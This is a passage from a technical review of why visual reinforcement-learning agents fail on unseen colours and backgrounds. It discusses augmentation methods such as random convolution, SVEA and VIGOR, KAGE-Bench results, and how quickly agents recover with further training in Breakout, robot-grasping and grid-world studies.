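In the linear example from the section on constant backgrounds, a light grey background lowered the agent's scores to −2.2 on the ground and −0.2 at a gap, so it never jumped. This is a decision error, because the scores still differ by 2 and raising both by 1.2 would restore perfect play. If the network replaced negative scores with zero before passing them on, both situations would produce zero. The same background would then cause a recognition error, because no later layer could tell the two situations apart.

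An agent can fail on unseen colours because its encoder loses information about the latent state or because its action layer uses that information badly. To find out which, one can freeze the trained encoder and train a small classifier to predict the latent state from its features, using recoloured images. If the classifier succeeds on new recoloured images, the encoder has kept the information and the fault lies in how the action layer uses it. If even a flexible classifier fails, the encoder has probably lost the information. Adjusting the action layer can fix only the second problem, because it can't restore information that the encoder has discarded.

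The encoder and the action layers also have to fit each other. Wang, Lian and Yu (2021), who used the same kind of colour test in DeepMind Control, argue in *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* that when a method updates the encoder after deployment, nothing guarantees that the new features will suit the unchanged action layers.

Success rates alone don't show whether an agent failed to recognise what it saw or recognised it but acted wrongly. PPO's failure to find a bed of a different design looks like a recognition error, but Srivastava and colleagues measured only success, not the agents' internal features. In KAGE-Bench, agents that jump at the wrong moment may have missed the gap, or detected it and responded too late.

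### Policies that hardly react to new colours

Some policies lose little or nothing. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained on three photographs did as well on a new photograph as on those three. In the houses, TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 lost at most 4 points when the surfaces changed in three of the five houses. Even ordinary PPO's performance hardly changed under new lighting, which altered the brightness of the whole picture fairly evenly.

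The first two cases both involved training on varied images. The KAGE-Bench agents trained on them during reinforcement learning, while DINOv2 was pretrained on a large image collection. But pretraining on many images is not enough by itself. With new surfaces, PPO succeeded 72 percent of the time with DINOv2, 53 percent with I-JEPA and 47 percent with MAE. The last two did worse than ordinary PPO, which learned its encoder from a single house and succeeded 59 percent of the time.

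DINOv2 is a larger network than the other two and was trained on more images, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped. The way the agent learns to act may matter too, because TD-MPC2 reached 89 percent with DINOv2 features, while PPO reached 72 percent with the same features. The two agents also differ in the number of weights they train, so TD-MPC2's planning ahead may not be the reason for the gap. Even the most robust combination's success fell from 100 to 70 percent in the house where new surfaces did the most harm.

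## Training for invariance to colour

If agents depend on colour because their training images never varied in colour, varying the colours should remove the dependence. KAGE-Bench supports this, since agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost far less performance on new colours than agents trained on black. Other methods alter the recorded images, hide the background or use an encoder trained elsewhere. Their results help test the explanations for why agents depend on colour.

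### An average over colours and agreement between them

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's appearance during training. If D is the distribution of training colours, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E_{ξ∼D}[ J(π; M_ξ) ],

which is the average return over those colours. A policy reaches the maximum if it takes the best action in every state under every colour in D. Its internal scores can still change with the colour, as long as the chosen action doesn't.

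Data augmentation recolours recorded images, so it works without access to the simulator. Let τ(o) be a recoloured copy of an image o. In Q-learning, one can train the value estimates for both towards the same target y, by minimising

(Q(o, a) − y)² + (Q(τ(o), a) − y)².

Writing Q̄ for the average of the two estimates, this sum equals

2(Q̄ − y)² + ½(Q(o, a) − Q(τ(o), a))².

The first term makes the average estimate accurate. The second penalises any disagreement between the two copies.

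The linear agent from the section on constant backgrounds shows which weights each method constrains. The agent computes a score z = u·x + w·c + b and jumps if z is above zero. If training uses black (c = 0) and white (c = 1) backgrounds, the scores for the same scene on the two backgrounds differ by w, so the disagreement is w².

| u | w | b | Play on black and white | Disagreement w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
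| 2 | 0 | −1 | perfect | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | perfect | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1 | misses gaps on white | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | never jumps | 0 |

With u = 2 and b = −1, any w between −1 and 1 gives the maximum return, so domain randomisation only limits w to a range. The disagreement penalty pushes w to zero but doesn't constrain u or b. An agent that never jumps has no disagreement, so the penalty is useful only when combined with the reward.

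A leftover w of −0.5 causes mistakes only when something else changes too. If the game draws a gap faintly, so that x is 0.6 instead of 1, the agent in the second row scores −0.3 on white and runs into the gap, while the agent in the first row scores 0.2 and still jumps.

With three colour channels, how the colours vary matters as well as how much. The disagreement between an image with background colour c₀ and a copy with colour c is (w·(c − c₀))², where w now stands for the three channel weights. If the original background is pure red, copies in pure green and pure blue leave the response to overall brightness unconstrained, as training on those three colours did. Adding a white copy removes that response. A filter that only makes the red brighter or darker constrains the red weight but leaves the green and blue weights at their starting values, however many copies it produces.

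### Random convolution layers

In 2019, Lee and colleagues proposed a simple way to vary colours in many directions at once. They put a convolutional layer with random weights in front of the agent's network and drew new weights at every training iteration. Each value in the altered image is a random weighted sum of the three colour channels over a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. A flat background of colour c therefore becomes Mc, where M is a random 3-by-3 matrix. The layer left the image unchanged with a probability of 10 percent. A small added penalty made the network's final features similar for the original and altered images. In tests, the agent averaged its action probabilities over ten random draws of the layer's weights.

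They compared this method with simpler augmentations on the single CoinRun level described earlier. Agents trained with one background, a blue desert, and were then tested on new ones.

| Training | Success on the training background (%) | Success on new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 100 | 34.6 |
| Grey images | 100 | 26.9 |
| Inverted colours, half the time | 95.0 | 37.5 |
| Randomly coloured boxes | 100 | 41.9 |
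| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
| Random convolution | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random convolution and feature penalty | 100 | 78.1 |

Weight penalties made no difference in this test, whereas random convolution more than doubled the success rate. This supports the view that the agents lacked variation in their training images. The simpler augmentations varied the images in fewer ways. Changing brightness, contrast and saturation, for example, leaves a blue sky some shade of blue or grey. The feature penalty added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between the three runs. The experiment doesn't isolate colour, because the new backgrounds also had different shapes and the 3 by 3 pixel filters used in random convolution change textures as well as colours.

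Training with random layers also changed what the encoder learned. Lee and colleagues recorded people playing the level on different backgrounds and passed the frames through the trained networks. For each frame on the training background, they found the frame with the most similar features on a new background, then looked for that frame's closest match on the training background. If the features depend on the situation rather than the background, the second match should be the original frame or one next to it. This happened for 19 percent of frames with ordinary PPO and 68 percent with random convolution and the feature penalty. Agents trained with random layers therefore probably made fewer recognition errors, in addition to any improvement in the action layer.

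Random convolution also did better than domain randomisation in two three-dimensional tasks, though the comparison favoured it. In a DeepMind Lab maze where agents collect objects, PPO trained in one visual style scored 55 points on new walls and floors. It scored 218 after training in 16 styles, and 358 with random convolution after training in a single style. In a block-lifting task with a simulated robot arm, the scores were 59 for one style, 169 for 25 styles and 357 for random convolution. But the 16 styles combined four floors with four walls, and the 25 styles combined five table colours with five block colours, while the random layers produced new images at every iteration. A simulator that drew a new colour for every episode might have closed much of the gap. The robot score for 25 styles also had a standard deviation of 156 over only three runs.

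A black training background could limit random convolution. A convolution with no constant term leaves black unchanged, whatever its weights. In KAGE-Bench, such layers would recolour the player and the platforms but leave the sky black, so flat patches of sky would still give the first-layer weights no gradient. The linear model therefore predicts that random convolution would help less on a purple sky than an augmentation that adds colour to the sky directly. Cherepanov and colleagues didn't test random convolution.

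Lee and colleagues also tested whether random convolution makes a network rely less on a spurious correlation. They trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 40 percent without augmentation, worse than guessing, and 84 percent with random convolution. Inverting half the training images also breaks the link between brightness and animal, but accuracy reached only 47 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The network may have learned to recognise inverted images and apply a separate rule to them. If so, an augmentation the network can detect may leave it using the shortcut on unaltered images. Turning the images grey raised accuracy to 71 percent, although it had not helped in CoinRun, so the ranking of simple augmentations depends on the task.

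### Stable targets and consistent predictions

Augmentation can make Q-learning unstable if it also alters the images used to compute the targets. The target is

y = r + γ max Q(o′, a′),

where o′ is the next image and the maximum is over the next action a′. Suppose that two actions are both truly worth 1, and that recolouring the next image shifts each estimate up or down by 0.5 at random. The larger of the two estimates is 1.5 in three cases out of four and 0.5 in the fourth, so it averages 1.25. Each target is then too high by 0.25γ, and the error feeds into later targets. With γ = 0.9, the values end up too high by 0.9 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.25.

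SVEA, a method from 2021, avoids this by computing the target from the unaltered next image. It trains the estimates for both the original and the strongly altered current image towards that target, as in the formula above. Park and colleagues compared it with DrQ-v2, which only shifts images by a few pixels. Averaged over seven kinds of visual change, SVEA scored 726 points against DrQ-v2's 626 on six DeepMind Control tasks, and 83 against 41 on four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, another simulator. These averages combine colour changes with others, such as lighting and moving backgrounds.

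VIGOR, a method Park and colleagues proposed in 2026, applies the idea of agreement to agents that plan ahead. Such an agent encodes the current image as a list of features z, predicts how the features will change after each possible action, and chooses the actions with the best predicted outcome. If a new colour distorts z, the error carries into every later prediction.

VIGOR shifts every training image slightly, then blends half of them with unrelated images. It adds two penalties to the training of TD-MPC2, the planning agent that also appeared in the tests with repainted houses. One compares the agent's predictions with the features of the images that actually followed:

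‖d(ẑ_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where d is the prediction model and ẑ_t may come from a blended image, but z_{t+1} always comes from one that was only shifted. The other penalises differences between the features of the same frame with and without blending.

The next table shows how much each part of the method contributes. It gives average returns with parts removed, under visual changes, on two tasks from each simulator.

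| Training | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Every image shifted, none blended | 690 | 113 |
| Every image blended, none shifted | 399 | 149 |
| Every image shifted and blended | 516 | 189 |
| VIGOR, half the images blended | 823 | 238 |
| VIGOR without either penalty | 627 | 79 |

Without the penalties, VIGOR did worse than agents trained on shifted images alone, so more varied images helped this agent only when training also made its features and predictions agree across them. Blending every image hurt performance in DeepMind Control but improved it in Robosuite, where the visual changes were more severe. In separate tests, Park and colleagues replaced blending with random convolution or with an augmentation that masks some of the image's spatial frequencies. Both versions remained robust, which suggests that the agreement matters more than the exact choice of augmentation,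 although blending worked better than random convolution.

Across all the tasks, VIGOR scored 778 on DeepMind Control and 132 on Robosuite, compared with 752 and 92 for the next-best method, SRM, and 599 and 40 for unmodified TD-MPC2. VIGOR's 44 percent lead over SRM on Robosuite is partly due to a few very high scores. Averaging only the middle half of the results reduces the lead to 16 percent, and the confidence intervals overlap (51 to 67 for VIGOR and 46 to 56 for SRM).

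Park and colleagues also changed only the background colour in the walking task and projected the agents' predicted features onto a two-dimensional map. VIGOR's predictions from the original and recoloured scenes largely overlapped, while unmodified TD-MPC2's predictions scattered and its return fell. Such maps can distort distances, so the drop in return is the stronger evidence. VIGOR still had difficulty with rotated cameras, which none of its augmentations imitate.

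### Masks, pretrained encoders and separated features

A mask removes the background instead of varying it. The visual attention method that Wang, Lian and Yu proposed in 2021 separates the foreground from the background, so that the policy can act on the foreground alone. In the linear model, a perfect mask sets c to zero in both training and testing, so the weight w never affects the score, though it may keep its random starting value. But the mask itself has to work on unseen colours. If it wrongly labels a purple sky as an object, the policy receives an image unlike any in its training.

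A mask also leaves the objects' colours unchanged. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that an agent can still overfit to the colour, texture or lighting of a segmented object. For example, even a perfect background mask would not have prevented the failures on red platforms in KAGE-Bench.

Using a pretrained encoder adds variation from other images. PIE-G (2022) freezes an encoder pretrained on a large image collection and trains only the later layers with reinforcement learning. It performed well under colour changes on the simulated robot hand, but in the repainted houses, some pretrained encoders did worse than one trained from scratch. This may be because general-purpose encoders keep colour information, which many image tasks need. If one feature measures how purple the sky is, and the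 training sky is always black, nothing in training determines the action layer's weight on that feature. Freezing the encoder then moves the problem from the first layer to a later one. A pretrained encoder helps most if its features hardly change with colour, or if the agent also trains on varied colours.

Wang and colleagues instead train the network to separate its features into content μ, which the policy uses, and style ε, which it doesn't. They make an altered copy of each image with either random convolution or blending, chosen with equal probability. Marking features of the altered copy with a prime, they combine three penalties:

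- ‖μ′_t − μ_t‖², which makes the content agree across the two copies
- ‖z_t − d(μ′_t, ε_t)‖², which makes a decoder d rebuild the original image's features z_t from the altered copy's content and the original's style
- ‖P(μ′_t, a_t) − μ_{t+1}‖², which makes the content and the chosen action predict the next content.

If the altered copy's content still included its new colours, they would conflict with the original style and make the features harder to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues add the prediction penalty because content can be irrelevant to the task, such as the agent's shadow. But a shadow moves with the body, so the agent's actions predict it well. The same is true of a background that scrolls as the agent moves forward. The penalty mainly discourages content that is hard to predict, so it may not remove the correlated backgrounds that cause overfitting.

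The three penalties also have a useless solution. If μ is always the same and ε contains all the features, the content agrees perfectly, the decoder can copy ε, and the next content is trivial to predict, so all three penalties are zero. The method uses a slowly updated copy of the network to help avoid such solutions. If the reward also trains the content features, it discourages this solution too, because a policy that receives constant features can't respond to the scene. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on DeepMind Control and robotic manipulation tasks. One could test whether the separation itself is responsible by training a classifier to predict the background colour from μ alone. If the classifier succeeded, the content would still include style.

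### Colour augmentation in KAGE-Bench

Cherepanov and colleagues tested several safeguards on eight of the hardest pairs in KAGE-Bench. One was PPO with an augmentation that covers part of the frame with a randomly coloured box. It improved performance on seven of the eight pairs.

| Change in the test | Success, PPO (%) | Success, PPO with boxes (%) | Return, PPO | Return, PPO with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
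| Seven shapes identical to the player | 6 | 34 | −618 | −191 |
| Four lights | 4 | 23 | −757 | −535 |
| Maximum brightness | 4 | 16 | −632 | −323 |
| Bright light at the centre | 1 | 11 | −1,071 | −577 |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | 1 | 3 | −856 | −683 |
| Cyan platforms turned red | 32 | 4 | −280 | −605 |

The other two pairs replaced a black background. On random noise, the boxes raised the return from −1,979 to −304. On purple, with the skeleton player, they raised it from −1,489 to −261. This is consistent with missing variation causing the failures on black. A coloured box gives the first-layer weights nonzero inputs where the frame is otherwise always black, and the agent is rewarded for playing correctly despite them. But the agents still performed much worse than in training, where their return was about −13. A box covers only part of the frame, so the agents never practised with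 a sky that was coloured everywhere.

Part of the improvement could come from more reliable training. All the runs with boxes reached 100 percent success in training, compared with averages of 60 to 95 percent for ordinary PPO. The two groups also used different software implementations. Dividing ordinary PPO's test success by its training success roughly corrects for seeds that never learned the game. This gives 8 percent for the identical shapes and 2 percent for the central light, still far below the 34 and 11 percent that agents trained with boxes reached.

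The boxes made the agents much worse at handling red platforms. The agents may have learned to ignore flat patches of unfamiliar colour, because such patches never affected their movement in training. A red platform is also such a patch, but the agent has to react to it. The results for rotated hues fit this explanation. Rotating cyan by 180 degrees turns it red, so if those runs used the default cyan platforms, both tests contained red platforms. Agents trained with boxes succeeded in only 3 and 4 percent of episodes in the two tests, their lowest rates in the table. One could test the explanation by leaving red and similar colours out of the boxes, which should raise success on red platforms if the explanation is right. Recolouring the platforms themselves in training should help more, since the agent would then learn that platforms can have any colour.

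The remaining methods, CURL, DrQ, SVEA and PPO with randomly cropped and stretched images, never learned the game, and each succeeded in only about 1 percent of training episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that these methods disrupt the positions of objects on the screen, which the agent needs to judge distances and time jumps. Cropping sometimes removes the player from the image.

The evidence supports this explanation fairly well for PPO. The runs with crops and the runs with boxes used the same learning algorithm, and only those with crops failed. Stretching also changes the apparent distance to a cliff. The explanation is less convincing for CURL, DrQ and SVEA. Unlike PPO, they reuse stored experience, and their settings may not suit this game. Shifting a whole image also leaves the distance between the player and a cliff unchanged, unless one of them moves out of view. Agents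 in DeepMind Control learn successfully from shifted images, so shifts don't generally prevent learning.

Running DrQ and SVEA on KAGE-Bench without shifts could separate the two causes. If they learned the game, the shifts would be the problem. If they still failed, the cause would be the algorithm or its settings. A further test could train PPO with shifts of one, two, four and eight pixels. If exact positions matter, success should decline as the shifts grow. Without such tests, SVEA's failure in this game is weak evidence about whether its way of using recoloured images works.

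### When colour carries information

Invariance to colour is harmful if the agent needs colour to choose the right action. Suppose an agent must go at a green light and stop at a red one, gaining 1 point for the right action and losing 1 for the wrong one. If an augmentation swaps red and green in half the training images, following the colour earns 0 points on average, so training does not reinforce the rule.

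Leaving some images unaltered keeps colour weakly informative. If 10 percent are unaltered and the rest have their colours swapped half the time, the displayed colour is right 55 percent of the time. Following it earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 points per decision, a tenth of the original advantage. An agent that always chose the better action would still learn to obey the lights, but it would need roughly a hundred times as many examples to detect the advantage, because the advantage is ten times smaller and the rewards are about as noisy.

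Lee and colleagues acknowledge that random convolution would fail if an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones that differed only in colour. They tested a milder version in CoinRun, where agents had to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones. Agents trained with random convolution learned the task and outperformed ordinary PPO on new backgrounds. But the coins were always in the same places, so the agents could, as Lee and colleagues say, use location instead of colour. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when another cue is available. Measuring how much losing colour harms performance would require swapping the coins' positions at random.

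Agents can still use colour in some ways after the random layers alter it. If an agent has to match a red key to a red door, both objects change to the same new colour, apart from effects at their edges, so the match remains visible. An agent could also work out an object's original colour by comparing it with something whose colour never varies in the unaltered game, such as the player. CoinRun uses the colours of two boxes in the corner of the frame to show the player's horizontal and vertical speed. The agents reached 100 percent success in training even though the random layers recoloured these boxes too. They may have read the speed from relative colours, or they may not have needed it on a single level practised for 100 million steps.

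Domain randomisation can more easily preserve colours that matter to the task, because a simulator records which object each pixel belongs to. It can recolour the sky, road and buildings without changing the traffic lights. An augmentation that alters the whole image treats all colours as nuisance features. In the maze with the yellow line, recolouring everything would teach the agent to look for lines of any colour, which is right only if the designer wants it to reach lines.

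## Recovery by further training with reward

An agent that fails in new colours can continue training in them with the same reward as before. This fine-tuning returns some agents to their old level after a tiny fraction of their original training. Others take as long as an agent trained from scratch, or longer, even though they have already learned the game and only the colours have changed.

### Measuring recovery

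The immediate drop in score is the generalisation gap before any training in the new colours. An agent's recovery time is the amount of new experience it needs to regain a stated share of its old score. Comparing the agent with one trained from scratch in the new colours shows whether the old training helped.

These measures can disagree. Suppose an agent scored 100 before the change, and its return after t million further steps is

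R(t) = L − (L − R₀)e^(−t/τ),

where R₀ is the return straight after the change, L is the level it approaches and τ sets how slowly it gets there. The table compares three invented agents with one trained from scratch.

| Agent | R₀ | L | τ | Million steps to reach 80 | Million steps to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| B | 70 | 100 | 20 | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| C | 40 | 85 | 2 | 4.4 | never |
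| From scratch | 0 | 100 | 8 | 12.9 | 18.4 |

B has the smallest drop, C is the first to reach 80, and A is the first to reach 90. B reaches 80 sooner than the agent trained from scratch but reaches 90 later. B still loses less in total, because the area between its curve and the old score is 600, compared with 800 for the agent trained from scratch.

How quickly an agent appears to recover also depends on the target return. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured learning speed as the median number of steps to 90 percent of maximum return, after smoothing the curves. If each agent is measured against its own maximum, C looks the fastest, at 3.3 million steps, even though it never gets back to its old score.

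### Breakout with added shapes

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, found that Breakout agents recovered very slowly with further training. They trained agents with A3C to score over 400 points, then drew extra shapes in the background: a brick-sized rectangle, a square that moved between three positions, a set of green lines, or diagonals on the left of the screen. The shapes didn't affect the ball or how points were scored, but the agents now scored at most 3 points.

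This change went beyond recolouring by adding shapes, whose edges an agent could mistake for bricks. The network received a single-channel image of 80 by 80 pixels, so a new colour would have appeared only as a change in brightness.

The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on each new version for 60 million frames, in four ways. In two, they updated every layer, starting either from all the old weights or with new random weights in the output layers. In the other two, they froze the first three convolutional layers and trained the rest, starting from either the old weights or random ones. They also trained new agents from scratch for comparison.

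None of the four beat training from scratch. Fine-tuning took as long in the best cases and longer in others. With the rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same number of frames. Each curve averages only three runs, and the fine-tuned runs with the rectangle varied widely, but a useful head start should still have been visible. The original agent had skills worth keeping, since it scored at least 300 without further training once an image translator redrew the new frames in the old style.

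Gamrian and Goldberg saw a similar collapse in Road Fighter, a car-racing game. An agent that scored over 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on each of the other three. Those levels have new backgrounds, but some also have narrower roads or sharper turns, so the failure is not due to appearance alone.

Other changes do less harm in Breakout. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested agents trained with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network. When the bricks stayed invisible until the ball hit them, the agents still averaged 43 points, compared with 68 for agents trained from scratch on that version.

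### A robot arm on a checkerboard

In *Never Stop Learning* (2020), Julian, Swanson and colleagues found that a real robot arm recovered much faster. It had learned to grasp from 580,000 recorded attempts with 1,000 objects, followed by 28,000 attempts during live training. The learning method, QT-Opt, is a form of Q-learning that reuses stored experience. On six difficult test objects, the robot succeeded 86 percent of the time.

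The robot's earlier training had always used a plain grey background, but changing the work surface to another uniform colour made no difference. A black-and-white checkerboard cut success to 50 percent, because the robot had only seen edges on objects and often tried to grasp the edges of the squares.

To adapt the robot, the researchers let it attempt more grasps on the checkerboard. They then updated its network 500,000 times, drawing half the examples from the new attempts and half from the original data. They repeated this with a bright halogen lamp and, as a check, with the unchanged task.

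| New grasps | Checkerboard, success (%) | Halogen lamp, success (%) | No change, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 32 | 86 |
| 25 | 67 | 23 | 98 |
| 50 | 48 | 16 | 81 |
| 100 | 71 | 52 | 84 |
| 200 | 47 | 44 | 78 |
| 400 | 89 | 58 | 93 |
| 800 | 90 | 63 | 89 |
| 800, from scratch | 0 | 4 | 0 |

On the checkerboard, 100 grasps took an hour and raised the robot's success rate to 71 percent. After 800 grasps, about 0.13 percent of the number used in its original training, the robot did as well as it had on the plain surface. Under the lamp, it regained only part of the success it had lost.

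Success rises and falls during training, which makes the recovery time ambiguous. To regain 80 percent of its old success rate, the robot must succeed in 69 percent of attempts. It first does so after 100 grasps, falls below that level at 200, and is above it again at 400 and 800. Some of this variation comes from using only 50 attempts per test, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the success rate is near 50 percent. But the fall from 71 to 47 percent is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the policies themselves probably differed.

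One likely reason is the fixed number of updates. In a test of another change, with the gripper moved 10 centimetres to the side, success rose until about 500,000 updates and then fell below its starting level as the network overfitted to the 400 new grasps. The best stopping point may differ for each set of data. The unchanged task gives a sense of the resulting noise, because success ranged from 78 to 98 percent even though the robot had nothing new to learn.

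The policies trained from scratch with the same update procedure failed almost completely, even on the plain surface, which shows that 800 grasps are far too few to learn grasping. It doesn't show that the pretrained robot would outperform a new one that had been fully trained. In Breakout, the agents trained from scratch had 60 million frames, more than the 43 million an earlier agent took to reach 300 points. The two studies therefore compare fine-tuning with training from scratch at very different stages. Even without that comparison, the robot recovered with a tiny fraction of its original experience, while the Breakout agents did not.

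### Swapped colours in an endless world

Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested a change closer to plain recolouring. Their agent moves through an endless grid world and sees the 11 by 11 patch of coloured cells around it. Collecting a green item earns 1 point and collecting a red one loses 1. Every 500,000 steps, the colours of the items and the background change, then change back.

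The researchers state that the reward stays the same in this experiment, so each kind of item keeps its value and only looks different. This makes the swap an appearance shift. They don't specify which colour replaces which. If the good items took on the old colour of the bad ones, the agent's habits would be worse than useless, because it would avoid the good items and seek out the bad.

PPO agents failed completely after the colours were swapped and did not recover until the old colours returned, when their performance immediately returned to its earlier level. PPO agents trained only in the swapped colours learned the task easily, and 500,000 steps are normally enough for that. By this measure, the earlier training made agents worse than untrained ones at learning the task in the swapped colours.

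Adding a curiosity bonus helped agents recover. The agent learned to predict its next observation and received extra reward when the prediction was wrong, which encouraged it to explore when it saw unfamiliar colours. The total reward was 0.85 times the prediction error plus 0.15 times the reward from the game. Agents with this bonus recovered much of their performance within 500,000 steps. In a longer run, with a single swap followed by 4 million steps, they recovered completely. Full recovery seems to have taken longer than learning the task originally.

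A simpler bonus for choosing actions more randomly also helped, though less than curiosity did. The reported p-values for these differences are tiny but overstate the certainty, because Steinparz and colleagues compared average rewards at many points along the same learning curves, and neighbouring points are not independent. Most experiments used only five seeds.

Recovery also depends on which colours change. When only the green of the good items and the white of the background were swapped, ordinary PPO recovered without any bonus.

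### A recoloured target

Güitta-López, Boal and López-López (2026), in *Evaluating the Perception, Understanding, and Forgetting of Progressive Neural Networks*, measured recovery after plain recolouring. Their simulated robot arm learned to reach a red cube using A3C and 64-by-64-pixel colour images. It succeeded in every test in the original colours. Success fell to 61 percent when the ground was made white and to 52 percent when the robot was made blue.

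For three of the changes, the researchers continued training with a progressive network. This method freezes the trained network (the teacher) and adds a smaller one (the student) that receives the teacher's internal features as extra inputs. The student starts with the teacher's policy but cannot overwrite the teacher's weights.

| Change | Success at first (%) | Best success (%) | Million steps to best | Success back in old colours (%) |
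|---|---|---|---|---|
| White target | 78.8 | 99.0 | 1.6 | 83.7 |
| White ground and sky | 69.8 | 94.7 | 5.7 | 80.9 |
| Blue target | 49.7 | 85.6 | 10.7 | 99.8 |

The first two students recovered fairly quickly compared with the teacher, which had trained for 70 million steps and needed about 40 million to level off. Recovery was slower after larger drops, but this pattern comes from only three changes, each with a single training seed.

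The student with the blue target never fully recovered. During training, its average return levelled off at about 15, while the other two students reached nearly 50. Its success rate overstates its recovery, because the final test counted any approach within 10 centimetres, while the limit in training was 5 centimetres. The student may have lacked capacity, since it had only 43,323 trainable weights, about a seventh as many as the teacher. Güitta-López and colleagues compared the students with the teacher's own learning curve in the original colours. They had no students trained from scratch in the new colours, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the teacher saved.

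### Exploration after a confident mistake

The experiments differ in how well the agent performed just after the change. The grasping robot still succeeded half the time on the checkerboard, so its new attempts included many successes to learn from. The Breakout agents scored almost nothing and rarely found out what would have worked.

A single decision shows why this can make a trained agent slower than a new one. Suppose the right action earns 1 point more than the wrong one, and the agent chooses it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is. Under gradient ascent with very small steps, the training time needed to move from θ₀ to θ₁ is

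F(θ₁) − F(θ₀), where F(θ) = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ).

| Starting probability of the right action | Time to reach 0.9 | Compared with a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.7 | 0.7 times |
| 0.5 (new agent) | 13.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 26.6 | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 121 | 9 times |
| 0.001 | 1,026 | 77 times |

An agent whose learned behaviour is still slightly better than chance on the new colours has a small head start. An agent that is confidently wrong has to unlearn its behaviour first, and it learns little from actions it rarely tries. PPO rescales its advantage estimates, which strengthens rare signals, but it can't learn from an action the agent never takes.

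The colour-swap experiment is the most direct evidence for this explanation, because adding an exploration bonus let agents recover where they otherwise failed. However, the agents received the bonus from the start of training, so their networks may have differed in other ways by the time of the swap. Adding the bonus only at the swap would be a cleaner test.

Lost exploration can't fully explain the Breakout results. The A3C agents already received a bonus for random actions. Giving them new random output layers should also have made their behaviour nearly as varied as a new agent's, while keeping what their earlier layers had learned. They still learned no faster than agents trained from scratch, so those earlier layers apparently helped them little with the changed picture.

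### Old data and the learning algorithm

The grasping robot trained on a mixture of old and new data, which might have protected it from overfitting or forgetting. Julian and colleagues varied this mixture in simulation, using robots that had learned to grasp opaque blocks and then had to grasp semi-transparent ones. The robots recovered faster when more of the data came from the new task, though old data may still help when a robot has only a few dozen new grasps.

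Steinparz and colleagues varied the size of DQN's replay buffer between 1,000 and 1 million steps. A smaller buffer discards experience in the old colours sooner. Using one helped a lot after they rotated the agent's view but only slightly after the colour swap, so stale data was not the main obstacle to recovering from the swap.

Old data might be more useful if its images matched the new condition. *EvoHIL* (2026), a robot training method, relights the images in recorded experience and keeps the recorded actions. If the new lighting doesn't change the scene's apparent geometry, the robot can train on the relit recordings without making new attempts. Errors in the relighting limit how many conditions this can cover.

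The Breakout agents learned on-policy, using only experience from the current policy for each update. The grasping robot learned off-policy, from stored experience, some of it collected by earlier policies. This difference alone doesn't predict which agents recover. In the grid world, on-policy PPO coped better with most changes than off-policy DQN, the opposite of what the Breakout and robot results suggest. The progressive networks recovered with A3C, the same algorithm that failed in Breakout. All of these comparisons also differ in more than the source of the data. PPO and DQN, for example, explore differently and learn different quantities.

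### Breadth of the original training

The robot had practised with 1,000 objects, while the Breakout agents had seen one game with one background. Broad practice could produce features that still work when the picture changes. Results from a simulation with coloured blocks fit this idea. The simulated robot learned from 43,000 grasps, and its success fell from 98 to about 15 percent when the blocks became semi-transparent. It then needed about 5,000 new grasps to recover, over ten times as many as the real robot needed on the checkerboard. But the real robot also started from a higher success rate and faced a different kind of change, so breadth may not be why it needed fewer grasps.

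Earlier practice at grasping clearly helped the robot recover. Julian and colleagues replaced its image layers with ones pretrained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and gave its other layers random weights. After 800 grasps, this robot succeeded 0 percent of the time on the checkerboard, compared with 90 percent for the one pretrained on grasping. Both the image layers and the action layers differed between the two robots, so the comparison doesn't show which the robot needed most. In the simulation, a robot with only its last layers replaced by random ones succeeded barely 30 percent of the time after 5,000 grasps, while a robot that kept all its layers had fully recovered by then.

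Farebrother and colleagues instead added weight penalties and dropout to the original training. The resulting features were easier to fine-tune on other versions of the same Atari games, and DQN needed considerably less experience. Many of those versions also changed speeds or rules, so the benefit may not fully carry over when only appearance changes. Poor original training can leave nothing worth reusing. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents pretrained on a small set of random behaviour improved no faster on better data than agents trained from scratch, though that experiment didn't change appearance.

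To test directly how the number of training backgrounds affects recovery, one could train groups of Breakout agents on one, ten or a hundred backgrounds until they scored equally well, then fine-tune them all on the same new background. To separate this effect from that of the immediate drop in score, one could instead choose a different new background for each group, so that every group's score drops by the same amount.

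### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Fine-tuning can also destroy skills that the agent will need later. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) with a simulated robot that had to complete four tasks in a row, from hammering in a nail to pushing an object around a wall. The robot had already mastered the last two tasks but forgot them while learning the first two, and in the end it did no better than a robot trained from scratch.

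To prevent this, the researchers stored situations from the original training and added the penalty

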